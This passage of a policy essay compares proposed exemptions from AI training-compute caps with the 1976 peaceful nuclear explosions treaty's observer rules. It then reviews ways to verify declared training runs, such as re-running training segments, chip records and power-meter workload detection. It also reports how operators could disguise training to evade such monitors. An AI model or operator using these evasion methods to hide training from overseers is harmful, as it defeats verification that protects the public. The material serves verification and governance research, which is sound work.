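A companion draft shows how many rulings that could require. *Article VIII*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict five kinds of research, including better methods for creating frontier models, training spread over many locations or suited to consumer hardware, and forms of AI other than machine learning. A special division of the treaty's governing body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which it would monitor, and "banned" work, and could interpret and change the categories. A note to the article acknowledges that even AlphaGo, the 2016 program that plays the board game Go,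 does not fit neatly into the stages people now use to describe AI training.

The division would need that power because training methods keep changing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, describes how developers now use data generated by other models and "self-play", in which a model learns from its own attempts. Most of the computation in such methods goes into running a model rather than adjusting its parameters, so a list that covered only the adjustment step would miss it.

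A list of methods works as an extra condition on runs below a cap, but it is a bad reason for letting a run exceed one. Any list would presumably include the transformer, the most familiar design, which developers also use for the largest general-purpose models. The sample clause in the opening table would therefore admit a huge chatbot built in the usual way and exclude a biology model with an original design. Scher and colleagues instead make explicit exceptions for safe, application-specific AI such as self-driving cars.

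### Ability: California's limited duty exemption

An exemption by ability most closely fits the reason for a cap, which is that some models could do dangerous things. Early drafts of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of very large models, contained an exemption of this kind, called a "limited duty exemption". A developer could claim it by giving reasonable assurance that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for possible changes to the model after training, and to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury. Legislators dropped the exemption from later drafts, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

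The allowance for later changes was the best part of the clause, since testing a model as it stands shows only what it can do today. But a developer that applies before training has to predict the model's abilities from those of smaller ones, and by the time there is a model to test, the run has already happened. This was tolerable in SB 1047, where the exemption only reduced a developer's duties. Under a cap, if the model failed the test, a forbidden model would already exist and its developer would have spent millions of dollars on it.

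It's also hard to say which abilities matter. The European Commission concluded that it could not precisely list the abilities that make a model general-purpose, because models and their uses vary so much. It used FLOP and type of output instead, and reserved ability as a criterion for exceptional cases. Erben and colleagues accept training computation as the best measure available before release, but find that its link with ability has weakened. They recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination rather than to track a fixed level of ability.

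Regulators could still use ability as a second check. If they exempted a weather model before training because of its field, they would test it afterwards to confirm that it couldn't write software. If it could, the developer would lose the exemption and have to delete the model.

### Does scientific training produce only scientific ability?

Defining an exemption by field assumes that a model learns only about the subject of its data. Recent experiments suggest this assumption is mostly right for models trained from scratch on scientific data but often wrong for those that start as general-purpose models.

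*Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025), by Breslow and colleagues, tested Evo 2 on puzzles that have nothing to do with biology. Each puzzle gave several examples of a hidden rule for changing one short string of symbols into another, and the model had to apply the rule to a new string. The researchers wrote the puzzles in DNA letters for Evo 2 and in ordinary symbols for language models. Evo 2's accuracy rose steadily each time they multiplied the number of examples, and the language models showed the same pattern. Nobody had trained Evo 2 to infer rules from examples, so it evidently picked up this general skill from predicting DNA.

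This exception to the assumption is real but limited. Evo 2 can use the skill only on problems translated into four letters, and inferring rules for short strings is much simpler than writing software. A regulator could reasonably exempt such a model and still want to test larger successors for the same skill.

The results are less reassuring for models that start as language models. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 openly available models that developers had trained further to reason. Most that did well in mathematics had not improved in other fields. The researchers then trained versions of one general-purpose model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, also did well in other fields, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost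 general abilities.

Both versions in that second experiment used data from the same field, so the training method must explain the difference. An exemption for "mathematical training" would have covered both, although only reinforcement learning produced a broadly better model. An exemption defined by field therefore also needs a condition on method when the run starts from a general-purpose model.

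Developers commonly make scientific models by further training general-purpose ones. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse released ether0, a model that designs molecules and reasons about chemistry in words. Its developers used 640,730 chemistry problems of 375 types, so an inspector who looked only at this data would have seen a purely scientific project. But they started from Mistral-Small, a general-purpose language model with 24 billion parameters. An inspector can't tell from the field of the new data what a model could already do, so the inspector must also see the starting model.

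#### Adding abilities later

The opposite danger is that somebody trains a narrow model under an exemption and broadens it afterwards. Two experiments from 2025 tested whether developers can keep knowledge of a subject out of a model by leaving that subject out of the training data.

The first used Evo 2, whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues trained the finished model further on the genomes of 110 such viruses. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had never seen. It also gained a slight ability to recognise mutations that help the virus behind Covid-19 evade the immune system, even though that virus was not among the 110. It scored 0.6 on this task, where guessing gives 0.5.

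*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, reported a more encouraging result for language models. The researchers filtered out text about biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. When they then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, the models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of such text. Safeguards that developers add after training failed much sooner.

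That attempt took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would allow up to 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model, about 8,000 times as much. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore good evidence that an attempt using so little compute will fail, but it doesn't show what a well-funded laboratory could do within the rules.

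Neither experiment tried to turn a scientific model into a general-purpose one, which would be a much bigger change. A developer who wanted a weather model to use language would have to train it almost from scratch, and might save little by starting with the weather model. A model like ether0 can already use language, so a developer would not need to add that ability.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

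An exemption defined by field could work for some training runs, although it failed for nuclear explosions. A weather model and a chatbot differ in their data, their output and usually their design, and an inspector can examine all three. No inspector could tell a nuclear device for digging canals from a warhead, even by looking inside. The exemption would work best for weather models and protein structure predictors such as AlphaFold, which developers can train without language data.

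The difference shrinks as scientists build language into their tools. They have good reason to, since a chemist can explain a problem to ether0 in words and follow its reasoning, and a doctor would want the same from a diagnostic model. But the language that makes a scientific model more useful also makes it more like the general-purpose models that the cap restricts, which weakens its claim to a field exemption.

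The clause also has to cover further training. In the EU, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. For an exempt model of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that rule would let a company add up to 10²⁴ FLOP of training on any data, as much as the lowest proposed cap allows for an entire new model. An exemption by field would need a much stricter rule that ends the exemption after any later training on data from outside the named field, however small the run.

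## Checking a declared explosion: the observers of the 1976 treaty

A rule that ends an exemption when its conditions are broken works only if an inspector can detect the breach. The PNE Treaty addressed this in a Protocol longer than the treaty itself. The Protocol set out what one government could check at the other's explosion, with specific limits in days, metres and numbers of people. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet delegate, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that such a detailed system was completely new in international law.

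The Soviet position on monitoring had shifted quickly. In the 1974 talks on weapon tests, the Soviet delegation put aside a scheme of separate quotas for tests of different sizes, which its ministries wanted, partly because it would have needed strict monitoring. Two years later, the Soviet government agreed to let American observers onto its territory. The U.S. Department of State told its NATO allies that the Soviets had never done this before.

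Moscow probably accepted inspection in return for an agreement it now wanted. According to Timerbaev, with Plowshare fading, the talks were really about limits on Soviet explosions, and his government needed an agreement under which its programme could continue.

### Limits for groups, and duties that grew with yield

The treaty limited single explosions to 150 kilotons and groups of explosions to 1,500 kilotons, so it had to define a group. According to the treaty text from the U.S. Department of State, explosions formed a group if each followed the last within five seconds and if straight lines of up to 40 kilometres each could link all the devices.

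Suppose the government carrying out the explosions declared a group of three 100-kiloton explosions but fired one of 200 kilotons and two of 50. The total would be the same, and seismometers thousands of kilometres away might not show the difference. The other side therefore had to be able to measure every explosion in a group whose total yield was above 150 kilotons.

The *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* increased the host's duties with the planned total yield.

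| Planned total yield | Data from the host beforehand | Observers | Instruments at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 kilotons | Purpose, place, date, total yield, type of rock | None | None |
| 50 to 75 | Also each device's yield, depth, position and timing | None | None |
| 75 to 100 | Also detailed geology | None | None |
| 100 to 150 | Also a map and a list of facilities | If both sides agreed | None for yield |
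| 150 to 500 | The same | By right | Yield measurement for each explosion |
| 500 to 1,500 | The same | By right | Yield measurement and a local seismic network |

For explosions declared at less than 100 kilotons, American officials thought that distant instruments and the host's data would be enough to show that the yield had not exceeded 150. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) gives the official estimate that, for a Soviet weapon test of about 150 kilotons, those instruments would measure the yield to within a factor of two 95 times out of 100. If they were as accurate at a gas field, a 150-kiloton explosion declared as 75 would have had about one chance in 40 of being measured at 75 or less.

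Seismic estimates of yield might have been less accurate for peaceful explosions because, as Timerbaev points out, these took place in unexpected locations, where nobody had studied how the rock along the way carried seismic waves. The Protocol was meant to address this problem by allowing observers at explosions planned between 100 and 150 kilotons if both sides agreed that they were needed to confirm the yield. But the host could refuse, so the Protocol was weakest for a single explosion planned just under the 150-kiloton limit.

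When a group of explosions totalled more than 500 kilotons, the worry was that the host might fire an extra, undeclared device at the same time as the others to hide it. Observers could set up a ring of seismometers within 15 kilometres of the devices, with up to five more stations than devices. A group this large could include no more than five explosions of 50 kilotons or less, probably because an undeclared one would be easier to hide among many small ones.

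### Notice and data for three 100-kiloton explosions

Suppose Soviet engineers plan to fire three 100-kiloton devices for a canal project, in separate holes 300 metres apart. The total is 300 kilotons, so American observers may come and measure each yield, but they may not set up a seismic network. The timetable is counted back from the day the engineers begin placing the devices.

| Days before placing begins | Step |
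|---|---|
| 180 | The Soviet side announces the purpose, place, date, total yield and type of rock |
| 150 | The American side says whose instruments it will use and, if its own, sends a sample set |
| 90 | The Soviet side returns the sample set |
| 60 | The Soviet side supplies the remaining data, including each device's depth to the nearest metre |
| 35 | Two sealed sets of American instruments reach the port of entry |
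| 20 | The observers may be at the site, and one set of instruments reaches them |

For a total of 100 kilotons or less, the host would have given first notice only 90 days ahead. If it later changed its plans in a way that required more checking, it had to wait another 90 days before the explosion unless the other side agreed to an earlier date. This rule prevented a government from announcing a small explosion, avoiding observers and then enlarging it at the last moment.

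The engineers also had to bury each device deep enough. The minimum depth in metres was

30 × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3.4),

which for 100 kilotons gives 30 × 3.87, or about 116 metres. This left room for digging. The American crater test Sedan had a slightly larger yield, and Nordyke gives its depth as 194 metres, yet it threw out a crater 100 metres deep. A canal builder who met the depth rule could still have broken the Limited Test Ban Treaty by sending debris across a border.

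#### The emergency clause

The treaty allowed a shorter procedure for uses that could not wait for months of preparation, such as sealing a runaway gas well, which Soviet engineers had done with nuclear explosions. The government planning the explosion had to tell the other side as soon as it decided to act, describe the circumstances, and supply the usual data at least 30 days before it began placing the device. The total yield could not exceed 100 kilotons.

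Because of that ceiling, a government could not invent an emergency to keep observers away from an explosion they had a right to attend. It could gain at most about two months. Even in a real emergency, a government could probably wait the 30 days. The well at Urtabulak had already burned for almost three years, and drilling a hole for the device took time anyway.

### Instruments that neither side had to take on trust

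The host government feared that foreign equipment would record more than the yield. Lamb explains that cables near a device also pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, a burst of electrical and magnetic energy, and that a detailed analysis of the pulse would reveal secrets of the device's design. The observing government feared that the host would tamper with the equipment or supply instruments that understated the yield.

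The Protocol let the observing side choose between the host's instruments and its own. If it chose the host's, the host's staff would install and run them while the observers watched, and the observers would receive copies of the data. If it chose its own, the host would first receive a complete set to study, with design information and operating instructions.

The observing side then shipped two more sets, identical to the first. The host picked one for use at the site and kept the other, which it could examine until 30 days after the explosion. Since the observing side could not know which set the host would pick, a spying circuit hidden in only one had an even chance of being in the set the host examined, and hiding circuits in both made that certain. The chosen set travelled to the site in its original sealed containers, to which the host added its own seals, so neither government could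 easily open it on the way without the other noticing.

A similar trick protected the recordings. Each set contained two recorders that ran at the same time during the explosion. Once both sides had copies of all the data, they chose at random, by an agreed method, which recorder the observers would take home. The host could hold the other for up to 30 days. If the observers had secretly stored something extra on one recorder, they had an even chance of leaving it with the host.

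These steps required no goodwill. They worked much like having one child cut a cake and the other choose a slice, and they cost little beyond some spare equipment. The method suits hardware that comes in identical copies and does one simple job. A computer running a large program is harder to examine, because a hidden function may be only a few lines of code.

### Observers at the site

The first observers would have been geologists. The yield measurement depends on the rock, so the Protocol allowed one person per hole plus three more, six in this example, to check the host's description of the rock. They could examine rock from the holes, and the host had to choose one of four ways to let them confirm where it came from. For instance, it could let them watch the last stretch of each hole being drilled, or take samples from the wall of the hole at points they picked.

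The number of observers checking the site and measuring the yields could not exceed the number of devices plus seven, so three devices allowed ten people. The observers had diplomatic immunity, and their own government paid for their travel and lodging. Soviet staff could accompany them everywhere.

Part of their job was to confirm that local circumstances were "consistent with the stated peaceful purposes". For a group of this size, they could visit the project's facilities and, along agreed routes, other places within 10 kilometres of the devices. At a canal they would presumably have looked for surveys, roads, earth-moving machines and a plausible route. These checks could have exposed a crude pretext, but could not have shown whether the engineers at a real canal also hoped to learn something about the device.

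The observers could watch the crew lower each device, confirm its depth and see the hole filled. They could then keep the entrance in view until everybody left for the explosion. It would have been hard to swap a device or slip a second one into the same hole. To catch a device in a separate, hidden tunnel, the observers would have had to find the tunnel, or signs of it, before the explosion, because with a total of 300 kilotons there would have been no seismic network to detect it.

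The device stayed hidden in its canister, and the observers had no access to its design documents. The negotiators barred the host from keeping those documents where they would get in the observers' way, because a host could otherwise have put secret papers in a building to keep the observers out.

Even photography followed this pattern. The observers brought instant cameras and said what they wanted photographed, but Soviet staff took the pictures, and each side got a copy on the spot. If a picture didn't show what the observers had asked for, the staff had to take another immediately.

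### Reading the yield from the shock wave

The observers' main task was to measure each explosion's yield by the hydrodynamic method. A nuclear explosion turns the device and the nearest rock into hot gas, which pushes a shock wave outwards. For the first few milliseconds the pressure is so high that rock behaves like a fluid, which gives the method its name. A larger explosion drives the wave faster, so observers can work out the yield from how far the wave has travelled at a given moment.

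The American technique uses a cable that the shock wave crushes. Before the explosion, the crew lowers the cable into the hole above the device. A recorder at the surface sends many thousands of electrical pulses a second down the cable, and each pulse bounces back from the point where the cable is crushed or shorted. As the wave climbs the hole, the cable gets shorter and the echoes return sooner. Their timing gives the wave's position to within several centimetres.

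Lamb gives the formula that the American government favoured in the 1980s for turning these positions into a yield. If R is the wave's distance from the centre of the explosion in metres, t the time since detonation in milliseconds and W the yield in kilotons, then

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475,

which simplifies to

R ≈ 6.29 × W^0.175 × t^0.475.

One millisecond after detonation, the wave from a 100-kiloton explosion has travelled 14.1 metres. The wave from an explosion at the 150-kiloton limit has travelled 15.1 metres, only one metre further. The yield W is proportional to the distance R raised to the power 1/0.175, or about 5.7, so an error of 1 per cent in the distance becomes an error of nearly 6 per cent in the yield.

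The Protocol's rules for placing the sensing equipment follow from this sensitivity. For devices of 20 kilotons or more, the equipment's lower end had to be 3 × (yield)^(1/3) metres from the bottom of the canister, or about 14 metres for 100 kilotons. The wave would reach that point roughly a millisecond after detonation. For a 100-kiloton explosion, Lamb's formula works best while the wave is between 10 and 21 metres out, so the cable would have covered about two-thirds of that range.

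In this example, the crew had to pack the hole out to 28 metres from each device with material at least 70 per cent as dense as the surrounding rock. Otherwise hot gas might have shot up the open hole and crushed the cable before the shock wave reached it. Canisters longer than 10 metres needed special agreement, because a long one can produce a shock wave shaped more like a cylinder than a sphere.

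Explosions in a group could also spoil one another's readings. Each device had to be at least 10 × (yield)^(1/3) metres, here 46 metres, from its neighbours' sensing equipment. If D is the actual distance in metres, the time between two explosions could not exceed

(D − 46) / 6 milliseconds.

With the holes 300 metres apart, that is about 42 milliseconds. The 6 in the formula represents a speed of 6 kilometres a second, a little faster than sound travels in granite. The rule thus required each device to explode before the wave from its neighbour could disturb the cable.

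#### How accurate the method was

The State Department said that for explosions above 50 kilotons at the Nevada test site, the method came within 15 per cent of the yield found by chemical analysis of the debris. The department expected an uncertainty of a factor of 1.3 at the main Soviet test site. Lamb doubted that this accuracy justified sending people to weapon test sites, because seismologists could match it from abroad once they had calibrated their instruments with explosions of known yield.

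His objection applies much less to peaceful explosions. A weapon test site hosts many explosions in the same rock, so calibration there is worthwhile. There might be only one or two at a canal or a gas field, and seismologists would have had nothing to calibrate against. Measuring next to the device avoided this problem and removed the uncertainty about thousands of kilometres of rock, but it introduced uncertainty about the nearest 20 metres.

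That remaining uncertainty could be large. The formula is based on experience with a few kinds of rock, mostly in Nevada. When Lamb applied it to a small explosion in alluvium, which is loose, stream-deposited material, he got only about 60 per cent of the true yield. An error of that size would make a 200-kiloton explosion look like a 120-kiloton one. Such errors are more likely with small explosions than large ones, but the risk helps explain why the Protocol gave geologists so much access.

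### The report afterwards

The observers could stay at the site for five days after it became safe to return. Within 90 days the host had to report the time and yield of each explosion and explain any differences from its earlier data. The other side could then ask questions until a year after the explosion, and the host had to answer within 30 days.

Neither the observers nor their government could stop an explosion they had doubts about, because the host had sole control over it. Complaints went to a Joint Consultative Commission, where the two governments could discuss compliance but no third party could rule on it. The observing side needed the host's consent to publish its measurements, though it could issue a statement that disclosed no information in which the host had proprietary rights. If the American team had measured 170 kilotons at one of the three holes, Washington would have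 had good evidence of a violation but limited ability to show it to anyone else.

### The 1990 Protocol and its lower thresholds

The 1976 rules provided for yield measurement only for groups of explosions with a combined yield above 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration decided that distant seismometers were not accurate enough and pressed for shock-wave measurements at weapon test sites as well. Lamb noticed that this would let a laboratory avoid measurement by moving its test elsewhere, calling it peaceful and declaring a yield of 150 kilotons or less. Nobody would then have the right to put a measuring cable down the hole.

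Negotiators worked on new Protocols to both treaties from November 1987 and signed them in June 1990. The new PNE Protocol closed the gap Lamb had described.

| Subject | 1976 Protocol | 1990 Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Observers without the host's consent | Above 150 kilotons | Above 35 kilotons |
| Shock-wave measurement | Groups above 150 kilotons | Any explosion above 50 kilotons |
| Local seismic network | Groups above 500 kilotons | Groups above 150 kilotons |
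| Groups above 150 kilotons | Allowed under the Protocol's own procedures | Allowed only after the two sides agree on specific procedures |
| Data before an emergency explosion | 30 days before placing | 60 days before placing |
| Lower end of the sensing cable | Distance from the canister's bottom depends on yield | 3 metres from the canister's near end |

For explosions above 50 kilotons, the observing side had to choose between measuring the yield and doing a simpler inspection of the site and rock. Emergency explosions, still limited to 100 kilotons, could now include no more than three devices, and the other side could measure them. A new rule barred explosions above 35 kilotons in cavities larger than 20,000 cubic metres unless the two sides had agreed how to check them. A large cavity muffles the seismic signal of an explosion inside it, and the Soviet Union had made cavities of that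 size to store gas condensate.

Under these rules, the canal project could have had a much larger observer party. With one recording station, 13 people could have come to measure the yields, 15 to run the seismic network and eight for administration and safety. That is 36 people, compared with ten under the old limit, not counting geologists in either case. But the observers would have taken home less. They would have made two copies of the shock-wave data, given the host one chosen by lot, and left with the other copy but no recorder. The host would have held all the equipment for up to 30 days before returning it.

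The 1990 Protocol was looser in one respect. The 1976 Protocol required the host to announce the purpose, place and yield of every peaceful explosion. The 1990 notification rules required this only for explosions above 35 kilotons. For smaller ones, the host had to give only the time of detonation, two days ahead, and confirm it afterwards.

Neither Protocol would have sent an observer to a typical Soviet explosion, because Soviet devices rarely exceeded 20 kilotons. Both Protocols concentrated on the 150-kiloton limit, which a 10-kiloton device at a gas field could not approach. But a weapon designer can learn a lot from a 10-kiloton explosion, and no observers would have been there to enforce the ban on testing new designs under the peaceful label.

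### What rules that nobody used can show

No observer ever attended a peaceful explosion under either Protocol. The treaty was written to cover explosions after 31 March 1976, but it had no legal force until December 1990. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* notes that both governments said they would respect the yield limit in the meantime. That commitment did not oblige them to admit observers. Both programmes had carried out their last explosions by 1988, and NTI's *PNE Treaty* reports that neither side has carried out another since the treaty took effect. The 1976 Protocol never took effect, because the new one replaced it first.

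According to McKown, Eilers and Williams (1995), in *Explosive Performance Measurements on Large, Multiple-Hole Arrays*, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory began developing the measuring equipment for these treaties in 1975 and used a later version, CORRTEX, on hundreds of nuclear tests and chemical explosions. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one explosion at a weapon test site. The agreement for these two explosions was 105 single-spaced pages long.

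McKown and colleagues describe the measurements as successful, and the equipment evidently worked. But the shock-wave readings from the American explosion, Kearsarge, were higher than expected. Lamb cites press reports that it should have yielded about 140 kilotons, and American seismic measurements gave a similar figure. One American shock-wave measurement gave slightly more than 150 kilotons and another slightly more than 160. Lamb calculates that if the true yield was 140 kilotons and the method was as accurate as the State Department said, two readings that high had about one chance in 300 of occurring together.

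At a real canal project, those readings would have made a compliant host appear to have violated the treaty. The two governments would have had to resolve the matter in their joint commission, perhaps while the observers were still at the site. The Protocols left no record of how they would have handled such a dispute, or of whether a host would have delayed visas, misplaced a container or found reasons to keep observers off a road. Although engineers can test a cable at any explosion, it takes repeated use of the procedures to learn how governments will behave.

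An unused agreement is still evidence of what rival governments will sign, but the first Protocol is better evidence than the second. The Soviet government signed the first while it still planned large group explosions for a canal, so it had reason to expect American observers. When it accepted the stricter terms of 1990, it had not carried out a peaceful explosion for almost two years, so it probably gave up very little by agreeing to inspections.

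## Checking a declared training run: its size, its purpose and hidden work

Observers under the 1976 treaty could measure an explosion but not look inside the device. Inspectors of a training run could see far more if the developer let them read the code, examine the data and test the finished model. They would have more trouble checking what the chips are doing, because a cluster of AI chips, unlike a nuclear device that explodes once, can do several jobs at once and looks the same whatever it is calculating.

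An inspector therefore has three claims to test, and each calls for different evidence.

| Claim | Methods that bear on it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The run is as large as declared | Calculation from code and data, chip counts, energy use | Extra operations on the same chips |
| It trains the declared model on the declared data | Reading code, sampling data, re-running parts of the training, testing saved copies | What the developer will do with the model |
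| Nothing else runs under its cover | Power and network monitoring, records kept by the chips | Work at other sites |

Suppose a research institute has an exemption to train a DNA model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion DNA letters. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per letter gives 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the lowest proposed cap. On 1,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of full speed, the run would take about 87 days.

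### Inspection under the 2025 draft agreement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted contains a procedure for inspecting any run above 10²² FLOP:

1. Before training starts, the government responsible reports the run to the agreement's technical body. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP.
2. The body's staff examine the code and data under supervision, either at the data centre or through a secure channel, while a log records what they open. If they do not get enough access, they can refuse the run.
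3. The staff approve in advance some small changes that the developer may make during training. The developer has to report any that it makes.
4. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre check that the code uses only approved techniques. Training cannot start until both sides have agreed in writing, and either can demand changes.
5. During and after the run, the government hands over saved copies of the model on request, including the finished one.
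6. If monitoring turns up worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body can order a pause.

Inspectors may not take away data or storage devices. For exempt runs above the cap, the draft provides for "oversight" by the technical body but gives no details. Inspecting those runs less closely than smaller ones would make little sense.

The procedure needs a lot of staff. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. These are serious objections to inspecting every data centre in the world, but they matter less for exemptions, because a handful of approved runs a year would justify keeping a team at each site for 87 days.

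Code and data are good evidence of the run's planned size. The inspectors can read the number of parameters from the code, count the DNA letters in the data and do the multiplication themselves.

Inspectors can also learn a good deal about what the model is for by sampling its training data, which at 10 trillion letters is too large for anyone to read. If 0.1 per cent of the data were ordinary text, a random sample of 5,000 passages would have a 99.3 per cent chance of including some. A sample is much worse at finding small amounts of dangerous data. About 330 viral genomes of 30,000 letters each, roughly the length of a coronavirus genome, would make up a millionth of the data, and the same sample would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of including any of that material. To find it, inspectors would have to search the whole data set by computer for known sequences.

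Inspectors can test saved copies to see what the model can do while there is still time to stop the run. If a supposed DNA model can answer questions in English, it was trained on something other than DNA. But the report and the code describe only what the developer plans to do, so someone still has to verify that the chips ran the planned training.

### Re-running parts of the training

The most direct way to do this is to repeat some of the work. Training is a long series of small updates, so an inspector with a saved copy from one moment and the data for the next few updates can calculate what the model should have become. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for checking scientific claims about trained models, shows how to do this without repeating the entire run:

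1. The developer divides the run into short segments. For each one it saves the model at the start and the end, and notes which data it used in between.
2. At regular intervals it publishes a fingerprint of these records, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered them.
3. Only then does a random draw decide which segments the inspector will check, so the developer cannot prepare honest records for those alone.
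4. The inspector restores the model from the start of each chosen segment, repeats the updates with the recorded data and compares the result with the saved end point. The comparison takes into account how far the model moved during the segment.

The random draw serves the same purpose as the lot that decided which recorder the 1976 observers took home. If the developer had falsified 1 per cent of the segments, an inspector who checked 100 would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one falsified segment. Checking 300 would raise the chance to 95 per cent.

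Re-running can also show where a run began. If the inspector has the model's starting parameters and they are random, the developer trained it from scratch. The same check would expose a supposedly scientific run that secretly started from a general-purpose model, as ether0 did openly.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a similar system on real training runs of language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their software makes a signed record of every update and repeats about 1 per cent of them. It lengthened training by at most 19 per cent in the largest test. It almost always detected swapped, added or missing data when there was enough to noticeably affect the model's behaviour. A checker can also ask whether the developer used a particular piece of data, which would suit an exemption that permits training on DNA but forbids the genomes of human viruses.

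For the institute's DNA model, repeating 1 per cent of the updates would take only 3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 21 hours on the same 1,000 chips. But the largest model in the experiment had only a twenty-fifth as many parameters as the DNA model, and the practical version of the system relies on a sealed program on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate that program. The assumption is reasonable for a university that wants other researchers to believe its results, but riskier for a government laboratory with expert hackers.

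To avoid relying on the developer's computers, governments could do the checks in a data centre that both sides trust, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests. The developer would send it the complete record of a run, and inspectors could confirm almost everything about the training, including the model's design, settings and data.

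Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that an inspector using such checks must establish both that running the declared program produces the claimed results and that nobody could fake a matching record without running it. Neither shows that the chips were doing nothing else. The institute could carry out its DNA run exactly as declared and still use spare capacity for a chatbot.

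### Records from the chips and the network

Inspectors could look for extra work using records saved by the chips. In Scher and Thiergart's version, each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of its memory, or a fingerprint of it, preferably with a digital signature to prove which chip made it. Inspectors could then compare the snapshots with the declared run. If a chip was working on another model when it saved a snapshot, its memory would hold numbers that the declared run could not have produced.

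Scher and Thiergart expected this to take one to five years to develop. The basic problem is that the owner controls the chip and may be able to change what it reports. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass monitoring, so their draft relies on on-site inspectors until better hardware exists. If the technical body cannot determine what a group of chips is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off.

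*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It concludes that governments could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building and installing special hardware. This optimism about future hardware is compatible with the pessimism about today's chips, but checks on an exemption granted next year would have to rely on today's chips.

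Another approach does not rely on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. Inspectors would get raw evidence of how the clusters were used, and neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. The record would still need interpreting, and it would contain less evidence about training than about inference (running finished models), because a training run can go on for weeks with little outside traffic.

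### What power measurements can detect

Every calculation uses electricity, and an inspector can clamp a meter to a cable to measure it without having to trust data from the chips. Several studies from 2026 have tested how much such a meter can reveal through workload classification, which means inferring from outside measurements what kind of computation chips are doing.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) placed a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip worked with 17 openly available language models or did one of 25 non-AI tasks. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power changes briefly whenever it updates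 the model's parameters, which never happens during inference.

The researchers then made 680 more recordings in which they disguised training in four ways. They trained the software on some disguises and tested it on others. It detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of the four disguises. Under the hardest one, the rate ranged from 48 to 88 per cent, and an extra test raised it to at least 98 per cent. An operator could therefore make detection less reliable, but the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent in the cases where the researchers reported the slowdown.

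#### A whole data centre

Putting a clamp on every chip is impractical at a large site, so in October Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked what a single meter for a whole data centre could show, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their total power rises and falls with the same rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues wrote software that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down.

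The software was tested only on simulated power data, because companies keep real measurements from large facilities private. In the simulation, it caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the windows without a large training run. The most effective disguises hid training in up to 73 per cent of windows, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In a small experiment with real training, those disguises roughly doubled or quadrupled the computation needed to reach the same result.

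If inspectors monitored 1,000 honest data centres for one day, each running only permitted inference and some small jobs, they would have 288 five-minute windows to check per site. Testing each window separately with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about 2,880 false alarms, nearly three per site and more than any inspectorate could investigate. The researchers' day-long test combines the windows before raising an alarm. It wrongly flagged 3 of 2,000 simulated days, which is equivalent to one or two of the 1,000 sites.

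This example does not cover honest training runs. The software looks for large training runs where there should be none, so it ought to flag the institute's DNA run every day for 87 days, and those alarms would be correct but useless. It also reacts to any other work with a regular rhythm. An inspector would need other evidence to tell which run a rhythm belongs to or how large that run is.

#### Comparing a chip with its declaration

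In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different approach that seems better suited to exemptions. The software learned to recognise only the declared work, which was inference and idling, and raised an alarm at anything else. The study again used one real H200, with 23.4 hours of recordings and a small language model of 168 million parameters.

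On the test day, the software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. At that rate, 1,000 separately monitored chips would give inspectors more than 100 false alarms an hour. One day with one chip is a weak basis for that estimate, but it suggests that a large site would have to combine the results from many chips.

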